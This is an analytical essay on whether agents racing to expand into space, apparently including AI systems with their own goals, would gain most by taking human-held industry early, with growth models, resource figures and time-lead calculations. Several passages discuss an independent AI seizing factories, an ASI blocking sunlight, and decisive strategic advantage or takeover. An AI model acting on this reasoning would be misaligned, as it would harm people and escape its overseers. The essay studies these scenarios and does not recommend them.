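# Why human-held resources on Earth may matter most at the start of a race to expand into space

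## What do humans hold at the start, and why might it matter to agents bound for space?

In an expansion race, several agents each try to grow their industry and claim resources in space before the others do. The agents might be countries, companies, or AI systems that pursue their own goals. The idea comes up in writing about advanced AI because machines able to do all human work could also build more machines, and there is no obvious reason for that growth to be limited to Earth. Most resources are in space. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, for example, and nearly all the rest escapes into interstellar space.

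Earth does, however, hold almost all of the industry that exists. The power stations, mines, steelworks and chip plants that a race would draw on at its start stand on this planet, and humans own them or depend on them. So there is a puzzle about motives. An agent that wants the output of the whole Sun would seem to have little cause to quarrel over a planet that catches so small a part of it. The opposing view is that such an agent would want human-held resources most at the very beginning, because it has little else to build with yet. ("Human-held resources" means the energy supply, land, materials, factories and infrastructure on Earth that humans own or depend on. It leaves out what nobody uses, such as ore still in the ground under a desert.)

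### Growth by doubling

The argument rests on exponential growth, which people often misjudge by intuition. Suppose a set of machines can build a second, equal set in a year, and the new machines then join the work. One set becomes two after a year, four after two years and eight after three, so the doubling time is one year. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays the same however large the industry becomes. Ordinary economies already grow roughly this way, but slowly. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the recent growth of countries at 2.3% a year, which doubles an economy in about 30 years.

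Ten doublings multiply the starting amount by about a thousand, twenty by about a million, and thirty by about a billion. A machine that joins at the start grows into about a thousand machines after ten doublings, so it adds about a thousand times as much as a machine that joins at that point. Likewise, if industry doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, as Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

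### The argument in steps

Parts of the argument appear in several works on AI and industrial growth. Together they form six steps, most of which depend on the answer to a further question.

1. Industry compounds. Once machines can replace human workers, their output can go into building more machines, and industry grows by doubling. What this step is worth depends on how fast automated industry could double on Earth, and on what would stop it.
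2. Agents compete. Each wants to be large when the claiming of space begins, and an agent that holds back while others grow falls behind them. How far behind is a matter of what it would lose by leaving human holdings alone.
3. The starting stock is on Earth. An agent's starting stock is the productive capital it controls when the race begins, and away from Earth there is almost none to control. The question for this step is how much must leave Earth before off-world industry can grow on its own.
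4. Humans hold much of what an agent could add to its starting stock. The figures further down bear on this one directly.
5. An early gain becomes a larger final share of space. For that, compounding has to turn a small early gain into a large lead, and then the lead has to become a permanent share. Either could fail without the other.
6. So the pressure to take human-held resources is greatest early. If that is right, the pressure should fade once space is reachable, and whether it really would is the last thing to settle.

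The second step has fairly direct support. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects the countries and companies that control automated industry to reinvest most of its output to keep up with one another. He also doubts that a ban would hold, since a country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer than its neighbours within a few years. Forethought's interview with him, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, also covers why competition makes low-growth restraint unstable. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that a nation or company that reached off-world resources first could come to dominate the others without any military action. These arguments are mostly about rival groups of humans. They apply to AI systems with their own goals only if there are several such systems of roughly comparable strength. A single dominant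 system would have no rivals to race, though it might have other reasons to hurry.

The fifth step is easy to overstate. Forethought notes that if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow exponentially at the same rate, it will still be eight times as large a century later. Similarly, an agent that seizes a factory early raises its share of all industry and keeps that larger share. The share keeps rising only if growth speeds up with size, or if claims in space go mostly to whoever is ahead.

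The sixth step also needs a premise that the list leaves out, that an agent gains more by taking resources than by trading for them. Forethought sketches a future in which AI systems built in the United States instruct workers in Germany on how to use existing German factories to make robots. The Germans keep the factories, and if the AI companies compete hard enough, they may also keep most of the gains. The starting stock matters just as much here as in the argument above, even though nobody has taken anything. "Pressure" therefore means what an agent stands to gain from controlling human holdings, not a forecast that it will seize them.

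### What Earth holds, in figures

*The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, an instalment of Binder's series on automated growth, puts world power use at about 18 terawatts (trillion watts), while Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts it at 20. The figure for sunlight is the 1,361 watts that arrive on each square metre above the atmosphere, multiplied by the area of the disc Earth presents to the Sun, which is 12,742 kilometres across. The rows for human-made mass, chips and launches are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

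| Resource | Approximate size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human power use | 18 to 20 terawatts | *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*; Energy Central |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 terawatts | Solar irradiance times Earth's cross-section |
| The Sun's output | 380 trillion terawatts | Standard astronomical value |
| Human-made mass (buildings, roads, machines and so on) | About 1 trillion tonnes | Order of magnitude |
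| The world's productive capital | About 400 trillion dollars | Forethought |
| Chip production | Under 10 square kilometres of silicon wafer a year | Order of magnitude |
| Launch capacity | A few thousand tonnes to orbit a year | Order of magnitude |

At the rate in the last row, a few thousand tonnes a year, lifting even one millionth of human-made mass into orbit would take centuries. Nobody could ship existing industry into space at anything like today's rates, so an off-world industry would have to grow from a small amount of equipment made in factories on Earth.

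The energy rows span about 44 doublings. Going from 20 terawatts to all the sunlight reaching Earth is a factor of about 8,700, or 13 doublings, and going from there to the Sun's whole output is a factor of about 2.2 billion, or another 31. At the historical pace of one doubling every 30 years, the first 13 would take about 390 years and all 44 would take around 1,300. The first figure agrees with Energy Central's estimate that tenfold growth per century would pass all the sunlight reaching Earth in about 400 years. If industry instead doubled every year (Binder's rough estimate for a fully automated economy), and if it somehow kept that up the whole way, all 44 doublings would take 44 years.

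Published inputs to the count of doublings vary, and some are wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse put Earth's share of the Sun's output at around two-billionths, which is more than four times too high. The share is the square of the ratio of Earth's radius to twice its distance from the Sun, or 4.5 in ten billion. Forethought's "less than 1 billionth" is correct. But its suggestion that harnessing the whole Sun could raise output by a factor of a billion compares the Sun's output with the sunlight that lands on Earth, and humans use only about one ten-thousandth as much power as that. Measured from present power use, the factor is nearly 20 trillion. These differences have little effect on the count, since MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure would shift the total by only about two doublings, and starting from 18 terawatts rather than 20 adds less than a fifth of one.

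The figure of 13 doublings needs a larger correction, because nobody could reach it in practice. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* puts the output of solar panels covering all of Earth's land at about 6,000 terawatts. That is a little over 8 doublings from today, and it leaves no land for anything else. Floating panels at sea could raise the limit, but growth powered by sunlight collected on Earth would probably still run short of room well before the thirteenth doubling.

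What humans now hold can look trivial compared with 44 doublings. An agent that controlled half of the world's power supply and took the other half would gain one doubling. Whether one doubling is worth having depends on how close the agent's rivals are and how small the agent was to begin with.

### Matter, sunlight and assembled industry

The term "Earth's resources" often covers raw matter, the flow of energy, and working industry. These differ greatly in how scarce they are and who holds them, and the argument is much stronger for working industry than for the other two.

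Raw matter is plentiful. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this on copper, which solar farms use heavily. They calculate that a hundredfold increase in world energy consumption would take about 20 billion tons of copper, while known reserves and discovered and estimated undiscovered deposits hold about 6.6 billion tons. Far more copper is spread thinly through ordinary rock. They estimate that the continental crust contains 132 trillion tons and say that 15% of this would be enough. Both numbers are mistaken, and both make the case look weaker than it is. The crustal mass they cite, converted correctly, gives about ten times as much copper, and 20 billion tons would be roughly 0.002% of that.

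Other elements would run short earlier. Building around 100 terawatts of the fast-built solar design in *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* would exhaust current reserves of caesium and iodine, and building about 1,000 terawatts would exhaust those of tin. Iodine could come from seawater, though, and designs without caesium should be possible. Binder adds that mining makes up only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth.

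Even plentiful matter can be hard to extract. Miners today process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. They would need to process about 17,000 tonnes if the rock had only the crust's average concentration of copper. An agent without good ore would therefore need far more energy and machinery to get the same amount, which would make those scarcer too.

Sunlight is also abundant, and most of it falls where nobody is using it. Oceans cover about 70% of the planet, and deserts cover a good part of the rest. At the yield implied by the figure of 6,000 terawatts for all land, raising world energy consumption a hundredfold would take about 30% of Earth's land, or an equal area of sea, which is around 12% of the ocean. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it would take less than 2% of oceans or deserts, which is too optimistic. Their calculation uses 2% of the ocean, and assumes a generous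 500 watts of sunlight per square metre and no losses in the panels. Electricity does more useful work than the same amount of energy in fuel, which somewhat narrows the gap between the two estimates.

Even on the less favourable figure, an agent could multiply today's power supply many times over without taking any of the power humans now use. But "unused" becomes harder to define as the agent captures more sunlight. Sunlight over the sea drives the weather and feeds fisheries, so humans depend on it even where they own nothing. Capturing a hundredth of a percent of it would probably harm nobody, but capturing a third could well do so, and at that scale there is little distinction between free sunlight and human-held sunlight.

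The scarce resource at the start is working industry, and humans own nearly all of it. Ore deposits and sunny stretches of sea can't be put to use without mining equipment, smelters, panel factories and power lines. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the economics of AGI (AI able to do the work that humans do), explains that such equipment would matter more than it does now because AI that replaces labour shifts importance from human to non-human factors of production, which include factories and data centres as well as money. Industry would then be limited by a shortage of machines rather than labour.

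Binder's account of the first years after AGI gives some idea of how severe that shortage would be. Today's economy is set up to produce consumer goods and services, and it has few autonomous robots or machine tools to make more of them. He expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. In this account, rising prices put early pressure on human-held industry even though no one is hostile to humans.

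Chips may be an even tighter constraint. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* had long thought it plausible that leading-edge semiconductor production would be the main bottleneck to doubling physical capital, but on reflection judged it unlikely to prevent a fast industrial expansion.

Some parts of the starting stock are also worth much less separately than together. Growth requires many different products, and Forethought observes that no country makes all of them. Even the chip supply chain depends on steps performed in different countries. In Forethought's illustration, a sudden end to trade temporarily cuts everyone's output to a third. An agent that seized one region's factories might therefore be unable to use much of the equipment. This makes seizing part of the network less valuable and controlling all of it more valuable.

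Forethought considers a single company with a monopoly on the best AI. Spending a trillion dollars a year on existing plant would not bring it level with the rest of the world, which holds 400 trillion dollars of capital. Starting from one trillion, it would have to double its own capital almost nine times to catch up. Taking control of existing industry would give it the same gain at once, whereas an agent that already held half would gain only one doubling. Human holdings therefore matter most to a newcomer with few machines of its own, and an AI system acting independently of its makers would presumably start out in that position.

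The 400 trillion dollars probably overstates what such an agent would want, because a lot of productive capital serves human workers and consumers. Binder's fast-growing automated economy produces machinery, materials, energy and factories, and needs few shops or office blocks. Only part of the starting stock could help build more industry, which makes that part scarcer, and it includes the power supply and heavy industry that human life also depends on.

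### Would an AI economy simply leave?

If space is so much richer than Earth, a powerful AI might go there and leave people alone. The essay *Ascended Economy?* describes an earlier, related idea, in which economic activity drifts away from human control until no connection is left. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this drift into a hopeful prediction. It predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human, will want resources that humans barely value or even understand, and will move its work to orbital platforms, deep-ocean installations and asteroids. Human economies would go back to farming, craft and care work, and to later generations it might seem as if ASI had never happened. On this view, the real danger comes from people who try to force the AI to stay inside the human economy, which would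 make it compete for what humans need.

Commenters focused their criticism on the early period. One commenter could imagine an ASI eventually having such good access to energy and matter that human holdings were not worth its time, but saw no reason to expect humans to survive until then. The ASI might block sunlight from the whole planet for a year or ten to increase its computing power, and only by doing so learn how to manage without destroying biospheres. The author accepted that separation describes a possible end state, not the transition to it, which "would be extremely dangerous". The author also agreed that humanity would do best not to build ASI, but expected somebody to build it by accident sooner or later.

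In a second exchange, a commenter asked whether resources that both ASI and humans value would simply flow to the ASI and never come back. The author replied that the same materials exist in far greater quantities off Earth, that a higher intelligence tends to want different things, that synthesis would probably take less energy than competing with humans, and that the two sides could negotiate over any remaining overlap. The author also listed conditions under which the model breaks down, including an ASI that faces resource constraints early, before it has developed alternatives, but thought this one unlikely. It looks closer to the normal case, given how few machine tools, robots and chip plants exist. Any agent that begins on Earth with a small stock and has rivals will face such constraints.

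The commenter answered that off-world resources are harder to get when starting from Earth, and that taking things from humans would hardly count as competition for an ASI. The author replied, "It's not that much harder," and argued that because Earth is only 0.0003% of the mass-energy in the solar system, people need only be marginally harder to take apart than the rest to gain time.

The percentage is right but rather misleading. Nearly all of the other 99.9997% is the Sun, which nobody can mine with any technology now in sight, and most of the rest is in the giant planets. Earth has about half of the rocky material in the inner solar system. The Moon, Mars, Mercury and the asteroids still contain a great deal of matter, so the author's broader point survives. But the "marginally harder" comparison helps humans only once an agent has equipment that can reach and work those alternatives.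 Until then, the easiest things to take apart are the ones beside the factories, already connected by roads and power lines. The author partly concedes this in the same reply, agreeing that what humans need and what ASI wants overlap most early on, while ASI's technology is still roughly the same as ours.

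## Does compounding turn a small early gain into a large lead?

An early machine grows a thousandfold over ten doublings, but so does every other machine that was running at the start, including rivals' machines. Compounding therefore preserves a small lead, but makes it a large one only if an agent's growth speeds up as its own industry gets bigger.

### Growth at a constant rate

Suppose two agents each double their industry every year, one starting from 101 factories and the other from 100. After ten years they have 103,424 and 102,400. The gap has grown from one factory to 1,024, but the leader is still only 1% larger. The extra thousand factories let it do little that its rival can't do with a hundred thousand.

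The size of the lead is easier to judge in time. Say the leader starts with 1 + g times as much stock as its rival, and both double in a time T. To reach the leader's starting size, the rival has to grow by a factor of 1 + g, which takes log₂(1 + g) doublings. So:

time lead = T × log₂(1 + g)

With a doubling time of one year, a 1% larger stock gives a time lead of about 5 days. A 10% larger stock gives 50 days, and twice the stock gives a full year. The time lead stays the same for the whole race, because the rival reaches each size the same number of days after the leader. Binder's remark that a two-year lead means four times the production uses the same formula to convert a time lead into a ratio of sizes. If both agents double every year throughout, one can be two years ahead only if it started with four times as much.

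Faster growth shortens the time lead. At the historical doubling time of 30 years, a 1% larger stock gives a lead of about five months. If industry doubled every month, the lead would be about ten hours.

Compounding does magnify a difference in growth rates, however. An agent that doubles 1.1 times a year against its rival's one would make up a twofold deficit in ten years, then gain another factor of two every decade. Chemists get the same result for self-copying molecules, which follow the same equations as factories that build factories. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, review competition between two kinds of molecule in a tank with a limited supply of ingredients. If growth is exponential, the faster copier completely displaces the slower one, even if the faster one was rare at first. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry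 (2012), in *The monetary growth order*, apply these equations to money and note that a large initial stock of the slower copier only delays the outcome.

An agent in an expansion race would usually gain more from raising its growth rate by a given percentage than from raising its starting stock by the same percentage. Some human-held resources could raise both. A warehouse of ordinary robots would just add to the stock, but the only plant that makes a scarce part might let everything else the agent owns grow faster.

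### Growth that speeds up with size

Growth is exponential when growing things don't affect one another. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* gives this condition for chemical replicators. But factories can make one another more productive. An invention costs the same to develop however many factories use it, and a larger industry can support more specialised suppliers. If these effects are strong enough, growth becomes superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy grows.

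Forethought expects AGI to make growth faster than exponential because an economy could then turn output into more labour, which would produce more output and so still more labour. Adding machines of an unchanging design would give only exponential growth, so technology has to improve as well. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains why. If doubling all the machines and workers doubles output, then doubling them and also improving the technology more than doubles it. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

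To illustrate superexponential growth, Forethought uses this curve, in which Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

On this curve, doubling the size of an economy doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and output becomes infinite after two years. No real economy could do that, so the curve can only describe growth up to some limit.

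The effect on a small lead is easiest to see by turning the equation upside down, which gives 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt. The value of 1/Y falls at the same speed for every agent, so the difference between two agents' values never changes. Let the leader start at size 1 and the laggard at 1 − d. The difference is then 1/(1 − d) − 1, or d/(1 − d). Once the leader has grown G-fold, its value is 1/G and the laggard's is 1/G + d/(1 − d). Dividing the laggard's value by the leader's gives the ratio of their sizes:

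leader ÷ laggard = 1 + Gd/(1 − d)

If the laggard starts 1% smaller than the leader, the leader is twice the laggard's size once it has grown a hundredfold, and about 11 times the laggard's size once it has grown a thousandfold.

Measured in time, though, the lead hasn't grown. If the leader's first doubling takes a year, the laggard is a little over seven days behind at the start and at every later size. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a post about leads in AI development, compares this to two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car is still three seconds behind when they reach the motorway. In the example here, a week hardly matters at first, but it matters much more once the leader has grown a hundredfold, because the leader then doubles in less than four days.

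The curve also assumes that the growth rate depends very strongly on size. Roodman uses a more general equation, in which the growth rate is proportional to size raised to some power. A power of 0 gives exponential growth, and a power of 1 gives Forethought's curve. Roodman's preferred estimate of the power, based on figures for world output since 10,000 BCE, is 0.55. The table shows how many times larger the leader becomes than a laggard that starts 1% smaller, under four assumptions about how growth depends on size.

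| Growth as an agent gets larger | Leader has grown 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows (yearly additions rise only with the square root of size) | 1.001 | 1.0003 | 1.00001 |
| Keeps a constant rate | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Speeds up, power of 0.55 | 1.13 | 1.5 | 92 |
| Speeds up, power of 1 | 2.0 | 11 | 10,000 |

With Roodman's estimate, a 1% deficit becomes a twofold gap only after the leader has grown about 3,100-fold, compared with a hundredfold on Forethought's curve. The estimate also deserves caution because, extended forward, Roodman's model has world output becoming infinite in a median year of 2047, and because the model is hard to reconcile with two centuries of nearly steady growth per person in the United States. The model also describes the world as a whole, so its evidence that a larger world economy grows faster does not show that the larger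 of two countries in the same world does.

The first row of the table describes an industry whose parts get in each other's way. In Kamimura and Kaneko's simulations, fast-copying molecules formed a tight cluster, and those in the middle had no room to copy themselves. Only the edge grew, so the number of molecules rose with the square of time in two dimensions and the cube of time in three. An industry that could add new plants only around its edges, or had to use steadily worse ore, would slow down in a similar way. Small agents would then grow proportionally faster than large ones, and an early lead would shrink. Even a slight slowdown matters over a long period. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry calculate that at 5% interest any sum grows 148-fold in a century. If the exponent in their growth equation falls from 1 to 0.95, one euro still grows 87-fold, but a billion euros grows only 5.5-fold.

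### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Forethought's Superexponential Growth Argument applies the accelerating curve to countries. If each country's growth rate rises with its own output, the largest will grow fastest and eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output, without attacking anyone. This requires output to double at least every couple of years. Forethought thinks technology near its limits could allow doublings in weeks. The essay then considers four objections, each of which makes the conditions for outgrowing the world stricter.

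Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so the size of the trading bloc is what matters. If the United States, which has about 25% of world output, stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have more than half, and Forethought thinks the United States could get there alone through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought says a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Since eight times 25% would be 200%, the comparison only works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give the United States a 73% share.

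Starting with slightly more than half is enough in principle, but it takes a lot of growth. By the formula above, a bloc that starts with 51% has to grow about 2,400-fold, or just over 11 doublings, before it produces 99% of output. With Roodman's power of 0.55, it has to grow roughly 86,000-fold, or more than 16 doublings. A bare majority would have to hold together and keep its technology from outsiders throughout.

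The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. The United States would have to rediscover much of what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines before it could make advanced chips alone. Forethought replies that a country with more than half of output could accept a temporary loss, provided its rivals suffered a similar one. If output doubles every few weeks, the country would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a deal that left it free to outgrow the others.

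That reply is much better late in a race than early on. If output drops to a third, as in Forethought's illustration of a sudden end to trade, and growth depends on output as it does on the accelerating curve, the growth rate also falls to a third. Recovery then takes four of the country's former doubling times. Late in the race, that might be a couple of months. Near the beginning, when doublings take a year, it would be four years, and any country that had stayed out of the quarrel could use that time to get ahead.

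### How quickly would laggards copy?

Forethought is least sure about technological diffusion, the spread of technology from those who develop it to those who copy it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting technology that already existed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built on training methods from American companies for its R1 model. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph showing how performance improved with more computation, made it easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can train on the outputs of any AI they can pay to use, and they can take apart any chip or robot they can get.

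To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales abroad. Forethought thinks that would take a large and closely coordinated effort. Such an effort might come from a small group that had seized power, or from allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries. American export controls on AI chips are already a step in that direction.

The spread of technology is a serious problem for the argument because it can remove the advantage of size even while growth is speeding up. If two agents always have the same technology, and their faster growth comes from better technology, their growth speeds up together and a 1% difference between them stays at 1%. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, found that among societies isolated from one another, those with larger initial populations had faster growth in technology and population.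 But he points out that once technology can spread, even after a long delay, a larger population no longer implies faster technological change. Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people, because it can make better use of technologies that others invented.

A delay in copying matters more when growth is faster. A country that copies everything a year late is only slightly behind if the leader's output doubles every 30 years, but twelve doublings behind if it doubles every month. The size of the lead therefore depends on whether copying would speed up too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that it would not. Even if innovation ran 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, he expects leaks and successful spying to become only a little more common, because they would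 still depend on people working in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Kokotajlo admits that Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thinks leaks are much harder to stop in a whole economy than in one AI project.

A developer with superintelligent AI might leak even less. If AI systems did all the research, no employee would know enough to give the secrets away, and a foreign government couldn't place a human spy among the researchers. AI systems would also be easier to keep from talking than a whole industry of people. A rival with weaker AI would probably struggle to hack in.

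This reply works well against spying, but companies also reveal a lot about their technology through what they sell. An AI developer makes most of its money from products and advice that customers can study, and its systems would be most useful in combination with factories and workers in other countries. How much customers could learn depends on their own AI. Engineers working at human speed might take months or years to understand a new robot, and by then it would be out of date. With AI nearly as good as the developer's, they could copy it about as quickly as the developer could design the next one.

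Kokotajlo later withdrew part of his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" is decisive strategic advantage, an advantage large enough to take over the world). He had treated a lead in secret ideas as if it were a lead in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead. If a project makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public sources, its lead in ideas grows slightly but its lead in time shrinks dramatically, because most of the acceleration comes from public discoveries that help its rivals equally. He still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough to take over the world if a project could keep it, but he now thinks keeping it would be much harder.

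Forethought's last objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Forethought suggests that a bloc might accept the risk, share an ideology that keeps it together, or use AI to make binding promises. A single country also has a government that can stop any part of it from breaking away. AI systems racing for themselves would have no such government, so an alliance between them would depend more on promises they could verify.

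### A company racing against a deadline

In the Forethought essay's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI would need its capital to double almost nine times to catch up with the rest of the world, but a competitor may soon match its AI. The company has nine months left once it has acquired its first $1 trillion of capital. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion, which is enough to catch up.

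The calculation favors the company because it holds everyone else's capital at $400 trillion for the whole nine months. If the rest of the world doubled its capital once a year, it would have about $670 trillion by then, and the company would fall short. Forethought thinks monthly doublings are unlikely straight after AGI, but in a later addition to the essay it says they are more plausible after AI systems have rapidly improved their own software.

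### What happens when growth reaches a ceiling

So far the leader has always had room to grow, but on Earth that room would run out. Covering all the land with solar panels would raise the power supply about 300-fold from today's level. If output rose in proportion to power, then by the time the land was full, a 1% deficit would have become a fourfold gap on Forethought's accelerating curve and a gap of about 24% with Roodman's exponent of 0.55. A bloc that began with 51% of output would have about 93% in the first case and 68% in the second. Output could grow further if industry used its power more efficiently, but Earth may be too small for a slight initial advantage to become overwhelming.

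The leader could also lose its advantage later. Forethought points out that a country far ahead in technology will eventually reach the limits of what technology can do and stop growing, and that other countries will then catch up. In the earlier example, a 1% deficit became a twofold gap after hundredfold growth, but the laggard was still only about a week behind. If the leader stopped growing at that point, the laggard would catch up about a week later, assuming it had the same room to grow.

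The laggard won't have the same room to grow if both agents draw on a common supply, such as sunny land, and the leader has taken most of it. More generally, a lead lasts after growth hits a ceiling only if the leader converts it into something lasting while still ahead. Forethought's main candidate is space resources, which would turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources.

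### What a small human-held stock is worth

The time-lead formula implies that human holdings are worth far more to a newcomer than to an established agent. Suppose an agent seized $1 trillion of useful human-held machinery, which is 0.25% of the world's productive capital. An agent that already had $100 billion would gain about three and a half doublings, and one that had $1 trillion would gain one doubling. An agent with $100 trillion would add only 1% to its capital, which is a lead of about 5 days if industry doubles every year. If fighting over the machinery, or getting it to work without its owners, delayed this largest agent's growth by a week, it would end up further behind than if it had left the machinery alone.

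Five days could still matter if something important happened during them. Suppose the company in Forethought's example had eight months rather than nine. Starting with $1 trillion, it would reach $256 trillion and miss its target. If it first took another $1 trillion from its human owners, it would reach $512 trillion and succeed. The extra trillion saves only one month, but without it the company would reach its target a month too late. If there is no such deadline, and rivals grow at the same rate or copy quickly, an agent that takes 1% more at the start can expect to have about 1% more at the end.

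## How fast could automated industry double on Earth, and what would stop it?

Even if solar panels covered all of its land, Earth's power supply could double only about eight more times. Those doublings would take about 250 years at the historical pace, eight years at one a year, and eight months at one a month. The doubling time therefore determines how long agents bound for space would have to rely on industry on Earth, and how much time people would have to settle who may use it.

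### From better-directed workers to self-copying machines

Davidson and Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), expect growth to speed up in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human labourers, for instance by watching through their phones and advising them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could double each worker's output, that better planning could triple firms' output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the workforce. Together these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round to ten. They base the estimate partly on studies in which the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and the top firms about three times as much.

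The tenfold estimate looks too high because it assumes that only labour is in short supply. Even a perfectly directed crew can't get more steel out of a furnace than the furnace can melt. Part 3 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses a measure of productivity that counts machines and materials as well as labour. On that measure, a plant more productive than 90% of its industry gets only about 50% more from its inputs than the average plant, and Binder expects AI to close about a third of the gap. Longer shifts would also raise output, but most of a tenfold increase would have to wait for new plants and power stations.

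In the second stage, robots replace the labourers, and factories can build more factories without people. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (their essay gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake). If all that value were new factories and machines, the capital stock would double in about two years. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of labour. They also expect better management by AI to cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

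Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and matched the best workers might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At $100,000 each, robots would pay for themselves in five months. But that price includes only rent on factory space, and a robot population that doubles every year needs new factories. A factory that would normally recover its cost over ten years would have to do so in one. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. They trust this method less than the first. Their appendix also gives "a few years" for the initial doubling time, so "about a year" is a rough estimate.

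The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things quickly because small objects take less time to make. To estimate the maximum speed, Davidson and Hadshar look at how fast living things multiply. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build a modern economy. The comparison suggests that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks.

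They also check whether growth could get that fast before Earth ran out of room. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they expect the number of robots to double one to five times for each doubling of the growth rate. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots, and 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about a billion times as many. At a middling rate of improvement, that much growth would cut the doubling time from a year to a few hours.

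This check depends heavily on starting with so few robots. Mines, factories and power stations already exist in huge numbers and have room for perhaps eight more doublings. At the same rate of improvement, eight doublings would only cut the doubling time from a year to about two months. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other kinds of capital could slow robot growth in this way.

### The rate at which capital copies itself

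Binder replaces these rough ratios with data from the US government's input-output tables, which list how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each industry uses, and companion tables, which list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses these tables to calculate the fastest rate at which the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Economists call this the Von Neumann growth rate.

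A made-up economy with two industries shows the method. Power stations make electricity, and workshops make machines. Making one machine uses half a unit of electricity. Supplying one unit of electricity a year occupies two machines, and making one machine a year occupies half a machine. Labour is free and nothing wears out.

Say this economy makes m machines a year. It needs 0.5m units of electricity, which tie up m machines in power stations, and it needs another 0.5m machines in workshops. It therefore has 1.5m machines in all and adds m a year:

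growth rate = m ÷ 1.5m = 0.67 a year

doubling time = 0.693 ÷ 0.67 = 1.04 years

The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate. If a tenth of the machines wore out every year, the growth rate would fall to 0.57 and the doubling time would rise to 1.2 years. If instead each unit of electricity required four machines rather than two, the economy would need 2.5m machines to make m machines a year, and doubling would take 1.7 years.

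Growth also depends on the mix of machines. With 100 machines in power stations and 50 in workshops, this economy makes 100 new machines a year. With 140 in power stations and 10 in workshops, it makes only 20, and most of its generating capacity sits idle.

Binder does the same calculation for 398 industries. He assumes that they are fully automated but otherwise use 2017 production methods and no new technology. In his model, robots cost $30,000 each, excluding their computers, and a server with eight AI chips replaces more than a hundred workers. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, and each row adds a cost to those above it.

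| Costs included | Emergency shifts, with normal maintenance | Plants that never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital only, with free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computing to replace workers | 11 months | 7 months |
| Doubled capital needs in mining, oil and gas | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
| Some output goes to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

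Robots and computing barely slow growth. Even if both cost ten times as much, an economy on emergency shifts would double in about 18 months, before counting the later rows. The computing figure is very uncertain because it rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that spans four orders of magnitude.

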